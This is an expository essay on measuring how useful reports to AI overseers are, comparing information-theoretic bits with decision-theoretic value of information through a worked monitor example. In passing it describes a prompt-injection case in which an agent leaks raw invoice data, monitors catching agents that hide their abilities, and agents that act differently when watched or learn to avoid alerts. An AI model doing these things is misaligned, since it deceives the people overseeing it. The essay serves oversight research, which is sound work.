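# Bits of information and decision value: what an AI overseer needs to be told

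## The overseer, the report and the decision

An overseer of an AI system is a person, team or institution that reads reports about the system and can allow, investigate or stop its actions. A report is anything that reaches the overseer, from a one-line alert to a log of a million words. The reporter is whoever or whatever produces the report, which may be the AI system itself. Overseers usually have far more material than they can read, so someone has to choose what they see. Reports can be scored using information theory, which engineers developed to design communication systems, by how much uncertainty they remove, measured in bits. They can also be scored using decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, by how much they improve the reader's choice. Economists call this improvement the value of information. The two scores often, but not always, rank reports in the same order.

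*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the choice of report matters. A user asks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note containing malicious instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

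At this point the user could read a bare permission request, a full log or a short statement of consequences. The permission request names the action and little else. The log lists every step in order, including the agent's selection of the raw rows. From the short statement, the user learns that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the auditor is about to receive it. Both facts are also in the log.

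Suppose the user has one minute to look at either the log or the statement. The log is long and full of steps the user would not have guessed. The statement takes a few seconds to read and could change the user's decision from yes to no. Which one should the user see? People would call either one "informative", but in different senses.

### States, probabilities and payoffs

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of states, acts and outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces these with the example of an umbrella. The two states are rain and no rain, which the chooser cannot control. The two acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. The state and the act together determine whether the chooser ends up dry and unencumbered, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet.

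The state is the relevant fact that the overseer is unsure of, such as whether a proposed action is harmful. A payoff is a number for how good or bad the outcome is when the overseer makes a given choice in a given state. Payoffs can be in dollars, hours or any other unit that lets us compare a needless delay with a data leak.

Engineers have built displays on this scheme before. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes a system that engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center began using in 1993 to monitor the Space Shuttle's propulsion. If something looked wrong during an engine burn, an engineer had to quickly decide whether to continue the burn, halt it or redirect fuel. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while halting too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. The state was the fault, if any, and a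 faulty sensor could look much like a faulty engine. The older screens showed crowded panels of pressures, temperatures and voltages. The new system added a list of possible faults with their probabilities and a list of possible actions ranked from best to worst.

To rank actions in this way, one needs a probability for each state. The prior is the probability that the overseer gives a state before reading a report, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

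posterior probability of harm = (prior probability of harm × probability of this report if the action is harmful) ÷ overall probability of this report

Under Bayes' rule, a report is evidence of harm only to the extent that it is more likely when the action is harmful than when it is safe. If the report is equally likely in both cases, the posterior equals the prior, no matter what else the report contains.

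An action's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state. An overseer who wants the best results over many decisions picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

### The harmful-action example

This report uses one small decision problem throughout. An AI agent proposes an action, and about one proposal in 200 is harmful, so the prior probability of harm is 0.005. The overseer can allow the action or hold it. Allowing a safe action gives a payoff of 0, and allowing a harmful one gives -100. Holding gives -1 in either case, because of the delay and the time someone spends checking.

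| | Safe (probability 0.995) | Harmful (probability 0.005) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | -100 | -0.5 |
| Hold | -1 | -1 | -1 |

The expected payoff of allowing an action is 0.995 × 0 + 0.005 × (-100) = -0.5. This is higher than the payoff of -1 for holding it, so an overseer with no report allows it. Across a thousand proposals, this policy lets through about five harmful actions, for a total payoff of about -500, compared with -1,000 for holding them all.

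If the probability of harm is *p*, allowing has an expected payoff of -100*p* and holding has a payoff of -1. The two are equal when *p* is 0.01, so the overseer should hold above that threshold and allow below it. The prior of 0.005 is half the threshold, so a report has to at least double the probability of harm to change what the overseer should do.

Meteorologists have long used a model with the same structure. A road authority can pay a cost C to protect against ice, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if ice forms. It should pay when the probability of ice exceeds C divided by L. In the overseer's case, that ratio is 1/100. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces this cost-loss model to work by Ångström in 1922.

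Now suppose the overseer receives reports from an automated monitor that sounds an alert for 80% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones. These figures are within reach of current systems. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had AI models review records of other agents' work. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught around 80% of the cases in which an agent had hidden its true abilities.

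Out of 100,000 proposed actions, 500 are harmful, and 400 of those set off the alert. The other 99,500 are safe, but 4,975 of those also set it off. So 400 of the 5,375 alerts are for harmful actions, which gives a posterior probability of harm of about 7.4%. An action that sets off the alert is still very probably safe, but 7.4% is well above the 1% threshold, so the overseer should hold the action. When there is no alert, 100 out of 94,625 actions are harmful, or about 0.1%, so the overseer should allow the action, as it would have done without a monitor.

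The example is greatly simplified so that every later quantity can be worked out by hand. Real overseers can often choose how thoroughly to inspect an action, but here "hold" covers every level of inspection and carries the same fixed loss. The example also assumes that whoever checks a held action always catches the harm, and that the overseer knows its prior to three decimal places, which few real overseers do.

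### Who oversees, and what they read

Many overseers are simply users. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with AI agents and then surveyed 115. The agents ask these people mid-task for permission to run a command, change a file or reach an outside resource. The practitioners judged agents mostly by what they could see, such as outputs, changed files, logs and reasoning traces, and had a weaker grasp of what the agents did out of sight.

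A user's oversight is also spread over time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) divides developers' oversight work into setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The same report can be useful at one of these stages and useless at another. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint placed after a payment is made or a message is sent comes too late to stop it.

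A monitoring team watches many agents at once, and software does most of its reading. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says monitoring is meant to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and then trigger automatic safeguards or human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers ahead of the human response in the company's internal system. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state. The three layers above it are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. The people who respond therefore depend on software both to read the agents' activity and to report on it.

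A regulator reads less often, and its decisions tend to concern a whole system or company. It can also decide what other overseers get to read. Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically (Article 12) and must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Article 14). *Agentic process evidence* (2026) treats these as separate duties, since a company can keep a complete log that nobody could use to intervene.

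These audiences need different information about the same event. According to Shi and DiFranzo, developers need the agent's detailed steps, operators need current warning signs, and auditors need permissions and the version of the policy in force. Someone whose booking the agent cancelled may need to know only what the agent did, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected.

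Reports vary as much as their readers. The smallest kind is an alert, which either sounds or does not. Silence is also a report, and in the example it lowers the probability of harm from 0.5% to 0.1%. A probability is more finely grained than an alert. An overseer who reads "7%" can choose what threshold to compare it with, whereas an alert's designer has already chosen the threshold.

An agent sends a permission request just before it acts, and the overseer answers yes or no. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the request include a plain-language summary of the action, a coloured marker showing how easily it can be undone, buttons to approve, reject or modify it, and an expandable panel with the agent's reasons. A plan comes before any work begins. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), some developers concentrate their supervision at this stage and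 have the agent help write the plan, so that hidden assumptions come out before the agent carries it out.

Logs are records of events in order, and they can be very long. When METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated a 2026 hack involving a swarm of AI agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Hall and Thompson report that the small team handed much of the reading to AI models and spent roughly $400,000 on them. The usual remedy for long logs is a summary, but a summary can leave out the decisive step, and sometimes the system that acted also writes the account that justifies the action.

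Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many AI models produce while they work through a task. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that overseers can search it for an intent to misbehave, which a record of actions may not reveal until later. They also warn that the method misses some misbehaviour and may not last. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists this text as one of four places overseers can look, along with internal activations, outward actions and messages between agents. Future models may reason in an internal form that people cannot read, and overseers would then lose this kind of report.

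### Four meanings of "informative"

A report's length does not depend on the state, so the log of a harmless task can be as long as the log of a theft. People who call a report informative may still mean that it is long. Length is easy to measure, and it matters because reading takes time.

They may mean that the message is surprising, in that the overseer would have given it a low probability beforehand. Suppose an agent that normally finishes a job in 12 steps takes 400 this time because a server kept dropping the connection. The log is unexpected, but if connections fail equally often in harmful and harmless jobs, the probability of harm stays at 0.005 by Bayes' rule.

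A report can also be informative because it reduces uncertainty about the state. Bits measure this reduction, and the usual measure, mutual information, averages it over all the messages the reporter might send. The averaging matters because a single message can leave the overseer less certain than before. For example, an overseer who thinks an action has a 0.5% chance of being harmful is close to sure it is safe, but is less sure after an alert raises that chance to 7.4%.

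Finally, a report can improve the decision. The economist Marschak (1968), in *Efficient Choice of Information Services*, used an example to distinguish this from reducing uncertainty. A man has invested everything in a company that has a 50% chance of being worthless a year from now. There is also a 50% chance of rain that day. A forecaster whom he trusts completely offers to tell him either outcome for $1,000. Each answer removes exactly one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. The man would still clearly prefer to know about the company, because he has much more to lose from its failure than from the rain.

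In the harmful-action example, the gap between information and decision value shows up around the threshold. A report that raises the probability of harm from 0.005 to 0.009 nearly doubles it, but the overseer still allows the action. If the report raises it slightly further, to 0.011, the overseer should hold the action. A report that proves the action safe removes all the uncertainty, yet the overseer does what it would have done on the prior alone. Horvitz and Barry's measure for displays accordingly gives revealed information a value of zero whenever the best action stays the same. That value applies only to a single message, and a monitor that sends reassurance today may still be well worth having because it would send a warning on other days.

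The log and the short statement in the invoice case differ in length and probably in surprise. On the other two measures, a perfectly patient user would lose nothing by taking the log, since anyone can work out the statement from it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants who got the log spent a median of about 39 seconds on each decision.

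## Bits: how much a report reduces uncertainty

In the invoice case, the user could work out the short statement from the log, so the log must contain at least as much information as the statement. Making this comparison exact requires a measure of information. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the standard one in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He asked how much capacity a telegraph or telephone line needs to carry the messages a source produces, and his answer depends only on how probable each message is.

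### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of an event is larger the less probable the event was:

surprisal = log₂(1 ÷ probability)

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and an event that is certain to happen has 0. In the harmful-action example, 1 proposed action in 200 is harmful, so learning that an action is harmful has a surprisal of 7.64 bits, while learning that it is safe has only 0.007.

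Entropy is the average surprisal over all the possible states, which makes it a measure of how uncertain the overseer is beforehand:

H(state) = sum of [probability × log₂(1 ÷ probability)] over all states

In the example, the overseer's initial uncertainty is 0.005 × 7.64 + 0.995 × 0.007, or about 0.045 bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, the most that any choice between two possibilities can have. The overseer starts with less than a twentieth of that because it would be right 99.5% of the time if it assumed every action was safe.

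Shannon used logarithms partly because they match the intuition that two punched cards hold twice as much information as one. A second card squares the number of messages that one can store, which doubles the logarithm of that number. He also proved that entropy is the only formula, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three reasonable conditions: it changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and gives the same total when someone splits one choice into two successive ones. But he thought the real justification for the definition was what one could do with it.

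Suppose a source sends four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Shannon's code labels them 0, 10, 110 and 111, giving the most common message the shortest label. It uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per message, compared with 2 if all the labels were the same length. This average equals the entropy of the source, and no code that lets the receiver recover every message has a lower average.

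### Information about the state

A report usually leaves some uncertainty behind. Conditional entropy is the average amount left, and mutual information is the average amount removed:

I(state; report) = H(state) − H(state | report)

When the monitor in the example sounds an alert, the probability of harm rises to 7.4% and the overseer's uncertainty rises to 0.382 bits, more than eight times what it was before. When the monitor is silent, the uncertainty falls to 0.012 bits. Alerts make up 5.4% of the messages, so the average uncertainty left is about 0.032 bits. The mutual information between the monitor's messages and harm is therefore about 0.0135 bits per action, or 30% of the original 0.045 bits. No report can carry more than 0.045 bits about harm in this example, because that is all the uncertainty there is to remove.

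The alert also has an entropy of its own, which measures how hard it is to predict whether it will sound. This is 0.302 bits, and more than 95% of it has nothing to do with whether the action is harmful. It comes from the monitor's errors, mostly from chance differences between the safe actions that set it off and those that do not. More errors can make a report harder to predict and less informative about the state at the same time:

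| Report on one action | Entropy of the report (bits) | Mutual information with harm (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect report of harm | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Monitor with 5% false alarms | 0.302 | 0.0135 |
| Same monitor with 20% false alarms | 0.728 | 0.0060 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 0 |
| Which of two equally likely libraries the agent used | 1 | 0 |

Noise makes a received signal more varied, so a careless reader of the theory could conclude that noise adds information. The mathematician Warren Weaver discussed this mistake in his introductory essay to Shannon and Weaver (1949), *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He called the added part "spurious" and said it must be subtracted to get the useful information.

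Unlike the coin toss, the library report is completely accurate. It carries a full bit about which library the agent used, 22 times as much information as the best possible report about harm. But if the two libraries are equally good and equally safe, it carries no information about harm. A number of bits therefore means little unless we specify which state the bits are about.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to mutual information. Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. It transmits 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If the line got half of them wrong, it would transmit zero bits, not 500, because the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin. In the harmful-action example, a monitor that never raises an alarm is correct for 99.5% of actions and provides zero bits.

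The conditional entropy also measures how much correction a report needs. Shannon imagined an observer who sees both the original message and the received one and sends corrections over a second line. He proved that this line needs a capacity equal to the conditional entropy. In the example, someone who knew the truth about 1,000 actions would need to send roughly 32 more bits to resolve all the doubt the monitor had left.

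### Summaries of summaries

Many overseers read reports made from other reports. One program may summarise a log, and another may turn the summary into a red or green light. The data-processing inequality limits what such a chain can achieve. If a program produces a summary from a log alone, without looking at the state again, then

I(state; summary) ≤ I(state; log)

To see why, imagine a reader who has both the log and the summary. This reader knows no more about the state than someone with only the log, because the summary came from the log. The reader also knows at least as much, on average, as someone with only the summary, because an extra document never raises average uncertainty. So the log carries at least as much information about the state as the summary.

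If a faulty relay between the monitor and the overseer loses a quarter of all alerts at random, the mutual information falls from 0.0135 to 0.0093 bits, and the overseer cannot recover the lost information from the alerts that arrive. However, if the log settles whether the action is harmful, a one-word summary can keep all of the log's information about harm.

The inequality doesn't apply to a reviewer who goes back to the evidence. An AI reviewer that opens report.csv and finds raw invoice rows may learn something that was never in the log. The inequality also assumes a reader who can draw every possible inference, with no limit on time or computation. Shannon's theory makes the same assumption when it assigns zero entropy to the digits of π produced by a machine, since the receiver could in principle compute them too. Shannon conceded that this might be impractical, in which case an engineer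 can treat the digits as random. A real overseer also has limited time and computation, so it can learn more from a summary than from the log, even though the summary has fewer bits.

### What the theory leaves out

Shannon's measure of information depends on the set of possible messages and their probabilities, not on what the messages mean. Messages often have meaning, he wrote, but "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem," because an engineer has to build a line that can carry any message the source might select. Weaver gave the example of a choice between two messages, the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes". If the two are equally likely, the choice involves one bit, and a single binary digit can tell the receiver which one the sender picked.

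Weaver divided the problems of communication into three levels. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols arrive. The semantic problem is how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem is how well the received meaning affects conduct "in the desired way". In the invoice case, the permission request could reach the user intact and still fail at the semantic level, because the user doesn't realise report.csv contains raw rows.

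According to Shannon and Weaver, limits at the technical level also apply to the levels of meaning and conduct, since neither can depend on symbols that never arrived. Weaver hoped we would eventually learn much more about meaning from the mathematics, but he supported this mainly with analogies.

Weaver's third level, effectiveness, is close to what an overseer cares about, but he defined it by the conduct the sender desires. An agent that wants approval and gets it through a misleading request has communicated effectively by this definition. The value of information depends instead on the payoffs of whoever makes the decision.

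### Judging experiments by bits

In Shannon's theory, the sender knows the message and wants the receiver to have it, but in oversight there may be nobody who knows the state. The statistician Dennis Lindley adapted the theory to this kind of case by treating an unknown quantity in nature as the signal and the data as the noisy channel through which a scientist receives it (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010, *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*).

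Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, scored an experiment by how much it would reduce the entropy of the scientist's beliefs, averaged over its possible results. This expected information gain is the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the data. A scientist can calculate it before running the experiment and choose the design with the highest score. Lindley intended it for cases where the aim is "to gain knowledge about the world" and no particular decision depends on the result. Some safety research fits this description, such as when a team wants to find out whether a model hides its abilities but doesn't yet know how anyone will use the answer.

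### The case for bits

The greatest practical advantage of bits is that they can be calculated without knowing the payoffs. A company that designs a log format for thousands of customers can't know how much a leak would harm each of them, but it can still estimate how much a given field reduces uncertainty about whether a leak occurred. Two overseers with the same prior will calculate the same number of bits, even if one has a hundred times more to lose.

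But they need the same prior. Suppose testers evaluate the monitor on a set of actions, half of them harmful. Its hit rate and false alarm rate are unchanged, but the monitor now provides 0.48 bits per action, about 35 times as much as in the original example. The testers start out far more uncertain, so the monitor has more uncertainty to remove.

We can also use bits to rank any two reports. The statistician David Blackwell ranked one report above another only if the first is at least as good in every decision problem, which leaves many pairs unranked. *A Survey on Entropy and Economic Behaviour* (2020) describes a proposal to extend this ranking to all pairs using the expected fall in entropy.

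Two reports on independent matters together provide the sum of their bits. If they concern the same matter, the total is the bits from the first plus whatever the second adds once the overseer has read the first. Two monitors like the one in the example, whose errors are independent, together provide 0.0253 bits. This is slightly less than twice the 0.0135 bits from one monitor, because part of what the second detects is already clear from the first.

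Finally, bits measure how much transmission and storage reports need. If a file marks each of 1,000 actions as safe or harmful, about five will be harmful, and the file's entropy is about 45 bits. Using one binary digit per action would take 1,000 digits, but listing the positions of the harmful actions, at ten digits each, takes only around 50. Shannon suggested a similar method for rare symbols, in which the sender marks each rare symbol and then gives the number of common symbols that follow.

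The saving depends on handling many actions together, which takes time. As Marschak noted, coding theory suits stored records, and a decision may be obsolete by the time a long block of events is ready to send. An overseer that must rule on each action as it comes up needs at least one whole binary digit per action, rather than 0.045 of one.

### Equal bits, unequal stakes

The decision analyst Ronald Howard made the best-known objection in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. If losing all your assets in the stock market is as probable as having whale steak for supper, the two events have the same surprisal, although the first would ruin you. Howard concluded that no theory based on probabilities alone could describe how much uncertainty matters to a decision maker.

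He backed this up with a calculation about a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. With no further information, the company should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would raise that expected profit by 1/96, whereas knowing the rival bid would raise it by 27/96.

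The two unknowns are much closer in bits than in value. Rounded to the nearest hundredth, the cost has about 6.6 bits of entropy and the rival bid about 7.6. The rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to control whether it wins. The values also don't add up as bits do. Knowing both figures is worth 29/96, which is more than the 28/96 they are worth separately.

Howard also wrote, too sweepingly, that attempts to use Shannon's theory outside communications had mostly "come to grief". Lindley's measure was already ten years old, and Ebrahimi and colleagues describe it as widely used to design experiments and build statistical models.

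Marschak made the same objection with his forecaster, who charges as much to predict rain as to predict financial ruin. He added that the two forecasts may not cost the same to produce. They do cost the same to send, because each answer is one yes-or-no symbol. Marschak compared this to transporting whiskey and gasoline. A gallon of whiskey costs more to make and gives the drinker more pleasure, but "a gallon is a gallon" to the haulier.

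The cost of finding something out has no simple relation to bits either. In another of Marschak's examples, an investigator takes noisy measurements to learn whether an average is slightly above or slightly below zero. If the two are equally likely beforehand, his formula implies that 100 measurements give the right answer 84% of the time, which provides 0.37 bits. 400 measurements provide 0.84 bits, and 900 provide about 0.99. The last 500 measurements cost five times as much as the first 100 and provide less than half as many bits.

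Marschak wrote that Shannon and his predecessor Ralph Hartley knew they were measuring the cost of communication. He blamed later writers for treating bits as a measure of information without saying what the measurement was for. Shannon's original theory counted every transmission error as equally bad. That may suit a telegraph company, but it doesn't suit an overseer who loses 100 by allowing a harmful action and 1 by holding a safe one. In *Economics of Information Systems*, Marschak (1969) credits Shannon with dropping this assumption in later work, where a "fidelity criterion" lets some errors count for more than others.

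The two kinds of measure are also less distinct than these examples suggest, as DeGroot argues in *Changes in Utility as Information*. When the decision is what probability to state, and the answer is scored logarithmically, the value of a report is exactly its mutual information with the outcome.

Howard's and Marschak's examples show that two reports can carry equal numbers of bits and differ greatly in value, so a report's value can't be calculated from bits alone. Bits can still measure how much data must be transmitted. For 1,000 actions, a record of which library the agent used takes about 1,000 binary digits, and a record of which actions were harmful can fit into about 50. The library record is still worth nothing to the overseer in the example, since both libraries are equally good.

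## Decision value: how much a report improves the choice

The value of information is how much better the overseer can expect to do with the report than without it, assuming it makes the best choice it can in each case.

### Definition and ceiling

value of a report = expected payoff of the best decision with the report − expected payoff of the best decision without it

Before reading, the overseer doesn't know which message will arrive, so the first term is an average over the possible messages. Each message contributes the highest expected payoff of any action under the posterior, weighted by the message's probability.

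In *Entropy, Information, and Decision*, Sneed (1967) used this definition to measure how informative the answer to a question is. The value belongs to the question rather than to either answer, since finding out whether a statement is true is worth exactly as much as finding out whether it is false. The value also depends on the available options. For example, a man would pay to know whether a used car needs a valve job only if he thinks he could buy the car.

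The value of perfect information is the value of a report that always reveals the state. In the harmful-action example, an overseer with this report allows every safe action and holds every harmful one, for an expected payoff of 0.995 × 0 + 0.005 × (-1) = -0.005. Without it, the overseer allows everything, for an expected payoff of -0.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.495 per action, on a scale where holding an action has a payoff of -1.

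No report about harm can be worth more than this. Howard called the source of perfect information a clairvoyant and compared its role to that of the Carnot engine, the ideal against which engineers judge real engines. The limit is useful even though no overseer can get perfect information. If reading a report on each action costs more than half as much as holding the action, the overseer should not read any, however accurate they are.

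Suppose the developers improve the monitor so that it catches 90% of harmful actions instead of 80%, with the same 5% false alarm rate. An alert then raises the probability of harm to about 8.3%, and silence lowers it to about 0.05%, so the overseer still holds the action after an alert and allows it after silence.

Out of 1,000 actions, the overseer holds about 54, for a payoff of -54. On average, half a harmful action gets through, for a payoff of -50. The total is about -104, compared with -500 without the monitor, so the monitor is worth about 0.396 per action. This is four fifths of the ceiling, although the monitor provides only about 0.017 of the 0.045 bits there are to learn. Much of the missing information concerns actions that set off the alert. The overseer remains quite unsure whether these are harmful, but it should hold an action with an 8.3% chance of harm just as it would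 hold one that is certain to be harmful.

### Reports that cannot change the action

A much weaker alert might sound for 50% of harmful actions and 30% of safe ones. When it sounds, the probability of harm rises only to 0.83%, below the 1% threshold, so the overseer should allow the action whether or not the alert sounds. The alert therefore doesn't change the payoff, and its value is zero.

The weak alert's value of zero depends on the payoffs. If a harmful action caused a loss of 150 instead of 100, the threshold for holding an action would fall to about 0.67%, and the overseer should hold the action when the weak alert sounds. The alert would then be worth about 0.074 per action.

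### Why free information never hurts on average

Can a report have negative value? If it costs nothing to read and the overseer uses it correctly, it can't. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sums it up as a comparison between the maximum of an average and the average of the maxima:

without the report: the maximum over actions of [the average over messages of the action's expected payoff]

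with the report: the average over messages of [the maximum over actions of the action's expected payoff]

After any message, the overseer can still take the action it would have chosen without the report, so the best action is at least as good as that one. This also holds on average over all the messages. The original action's average payoff is the same as without the report, because the posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the messages, average to the prior. So the second line is at least as large as the first. They are equal only if a single action is best after every message that might arrive, as with the weak alert.

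The statistician Leonard Savage gave the intuition in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) when he wrote that the person is "free to ignore the observation".

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability that uses more evidence if one that uses less is already correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the puzzle and its solution further back. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, about a person choosing a series of bets. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had already proved a similar result in a two-page note, published only decades later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

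Someone could object that Good showed only why we should gather new evidence, when Ayer had asked about evidence we already have. Torsell explains that Good replied that existing evidence is like a record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. Similarly, an overseer with a stored log already has the evidence but still has to decide whether to look at it.

### When the theorem's premises fail

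One assumption is that the overseer knows how reliable the report is. Suppose a vendor claims that the weak alert has a false alarm rate of 5%, but the actual rate is 30%. An overseer that believes the vendor calculates a 4.8% chance of harm after each alert, so it holds the action. Out of 1,000 actions, it holds about 301 and still lets through 2.5 harmful ones. The total payoff is -551, which is worse than the -500 from ignoring the alert.

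Reading must also take negligible time and money. The decision analyst James Matheson added prices for information to Howard's bidding example and scaled the profits up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company could learn its own costs exactly by building a prototype for $20,000, but this would raise its expected profit by only about $10,400, so it would be better off not building one. The best choice was a rough simulation with three random samples, which cost $1,450 and raised expected profit by $2,270.

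Less obviously, knowing something can itself make a person worse off. Savage considered a sick man who already has the best medical care and could find out whether his illness is fatal. If knowing would ruin the time he has left, it may be rational for him to refuse to find out. Schwarz gives a milder case, in which someone who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense is better off not knowing who the villain is.

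The decision to look can also be connected to the state. In another of Schwarz's examples, a reliable predictor has guessed whether a person will look out of the window. If she expected the person to look, she put $1 in a black box and left a white box empty. If not, she put $2 in the white box and left the black box empty. Someone who thinks the two guesses equally likely can take the white box without looking, for an expected $1. Looking would convince them that the predictor had expected it, so they would take the black box, whose expected value before they looked was only 50 cents. Schwarz's calculation uses causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Few overseers face such a predictor, but an AI agent may well behave differently when it expects someone to read its log.

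Even an overseer that knows each report's reliability may combine reports incorrectly. Suppose a second program repeats the weak alert, and the overseer treats the repeat as independent confirmation. When both alerts sound, the overseer calculates a 1.4% chance of harm and holds the action. The true probability is still 0.83%, and the overseer loses as much as the overseer that believed the vendor.

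*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this error, known as correlation neglect. For squared error and some other common losses, it shows that the actual benefit of AI advice equals the value it would have if people used it perfectly, minus a penalty for misuse, which can be larger than that value. In the paper's model, a person who neglects correlation still benefits from AI advice when little of the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. With moderate overlap, the advice makes the person's decisions worse unless the AI is strong enough to make up for the double counting.

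The last premise is that the reporter doesn't choose its messages strategically. The theorem can still hold if the reporter sometimes lies. Howard noted that a source might be imperfect through "incompetence or mendacity", and an overseer who knows how often a source lies can allow for this as it would for any other noise. A reporter that adapts its messages to the overseer's rule is much harder to allow for. If an agent learns which actions set off the alert and avoids only those, the absence of an alert no longer means that the probability of harm is 0.05%.

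### Could it change the action, how often, and does the change help?

People who call a report useful for decisions may mean that it could change the action, that it often does, or that the changes make things better. Only the last of these is value. The reports discussed so far rank differently on each:

| Report | Could it change the best action? | Actions changed per 1,000 | Value per 1,000 actions |
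|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect report | Yes | 5 | 495 |
| Alert with 90% hits and 5% false alarms | Yes | 54 | 396 |
| Weak alert, used correctly | No | 0 | 0 |
| Weak alert, overseer holds whenever it sounds | No | 301 | -51 |

Of the three reports that change any actions, the perfect report changes the fewest and is worth the most. The improved monitor changes about eleven times as many, and more than 90% of those changes are mistakes in hindsight. It is still valuable because each needless hold adds only 1 to the total loss, while each harmful action it stops reduces the loss by 99.

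Medical researchers have had to make the same distinction. *Evaluating the clinical utility of iodine-123 scans in follow-up*, a study of thyroid cancer scans, found that 13 of 55 scans changed the patient's management. This figure measures how often the scans changed decisions, but not whether patients were better off.

*Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* notes that extra findings from breast MRI lead some patients to have more extensive surgery, but it is unclear whether this improves their health. The paper also describes a trial in which scans for low back pain made doctors more confident in their diagnoses without changing their treatment plans. Some back pain patients still did slightly better after imaging, which researchers attributed to reassurance. The value of information as defined here excludes such benefits because they don't come from a better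 choice.

Radiologists often evaluate imaging with a six-level scale that Fryback and Thornbury developed in 1991. It begins with whether a machine produces a reliable image, moves up through diagnostic accuracy and changes in treatment, and ends with the costs and benefits to society. Success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. According to *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, research rarely gets beyond the lower levels, and greater accuracy often fails to improve patients' outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* adapts the scale to commercial AI products. On this scale, an AI monitor's hit rate and false alarm rate would belong at the level of diagnostic accuracy. A count of the actions it stopped would rank higher, but below evidence that stopping them did any good.

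### Objections to decision value

An overseer may not need exact payoffs to choose a policy, which helps because few could defend the claim that a harmful action is exactly 100 times as bad as a hold. With the improved monitor, holding on alerts and allowing on silence is the best policy whenever harm is between about 12 and 1,900 times as bad as a hold. The monitor's value varies within this range but is always positive. Outside the range, the overseer does best to ignore the monitor and allow everything if the ratio is lower, or hold everything if it is higher.

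Marschak suggested a similar approach for a manager who can't say how much benefit would justify a given cost. The manager can first discard any information service if another is at least as good on both benefit and cost and better on one of them. The manager can then try different exchange rates between benefit and cost on the services that remain. The manager still has to make a judgment about payoffs, but can do so by comparing real options.

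Deciding whose payoffs should count is harder. Suppose the company running the agent bears only 10 of the 100 that a harmful action costs, and its customers bear the rest. The company's threshold for holding an action is then 10%. Since the improved alert raises the probability of harm to only 8.3%, a company that cares only about its own losses should ignore it. The alert is then worth nothing to the company, even though acting on it would be worth 0.396 per action to the company and its customers combined.

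Decision theory can't settle whose losses matter, but it does show where the company's interests diverge from its customers'. The alert would be worth acting on if the company had to compensate its customers in full. Good's theorem also concerns only the decision-maker's payoffs. In Howard's bidding example, the company gains by learning its rival's bid, but the rival may lose the contract.

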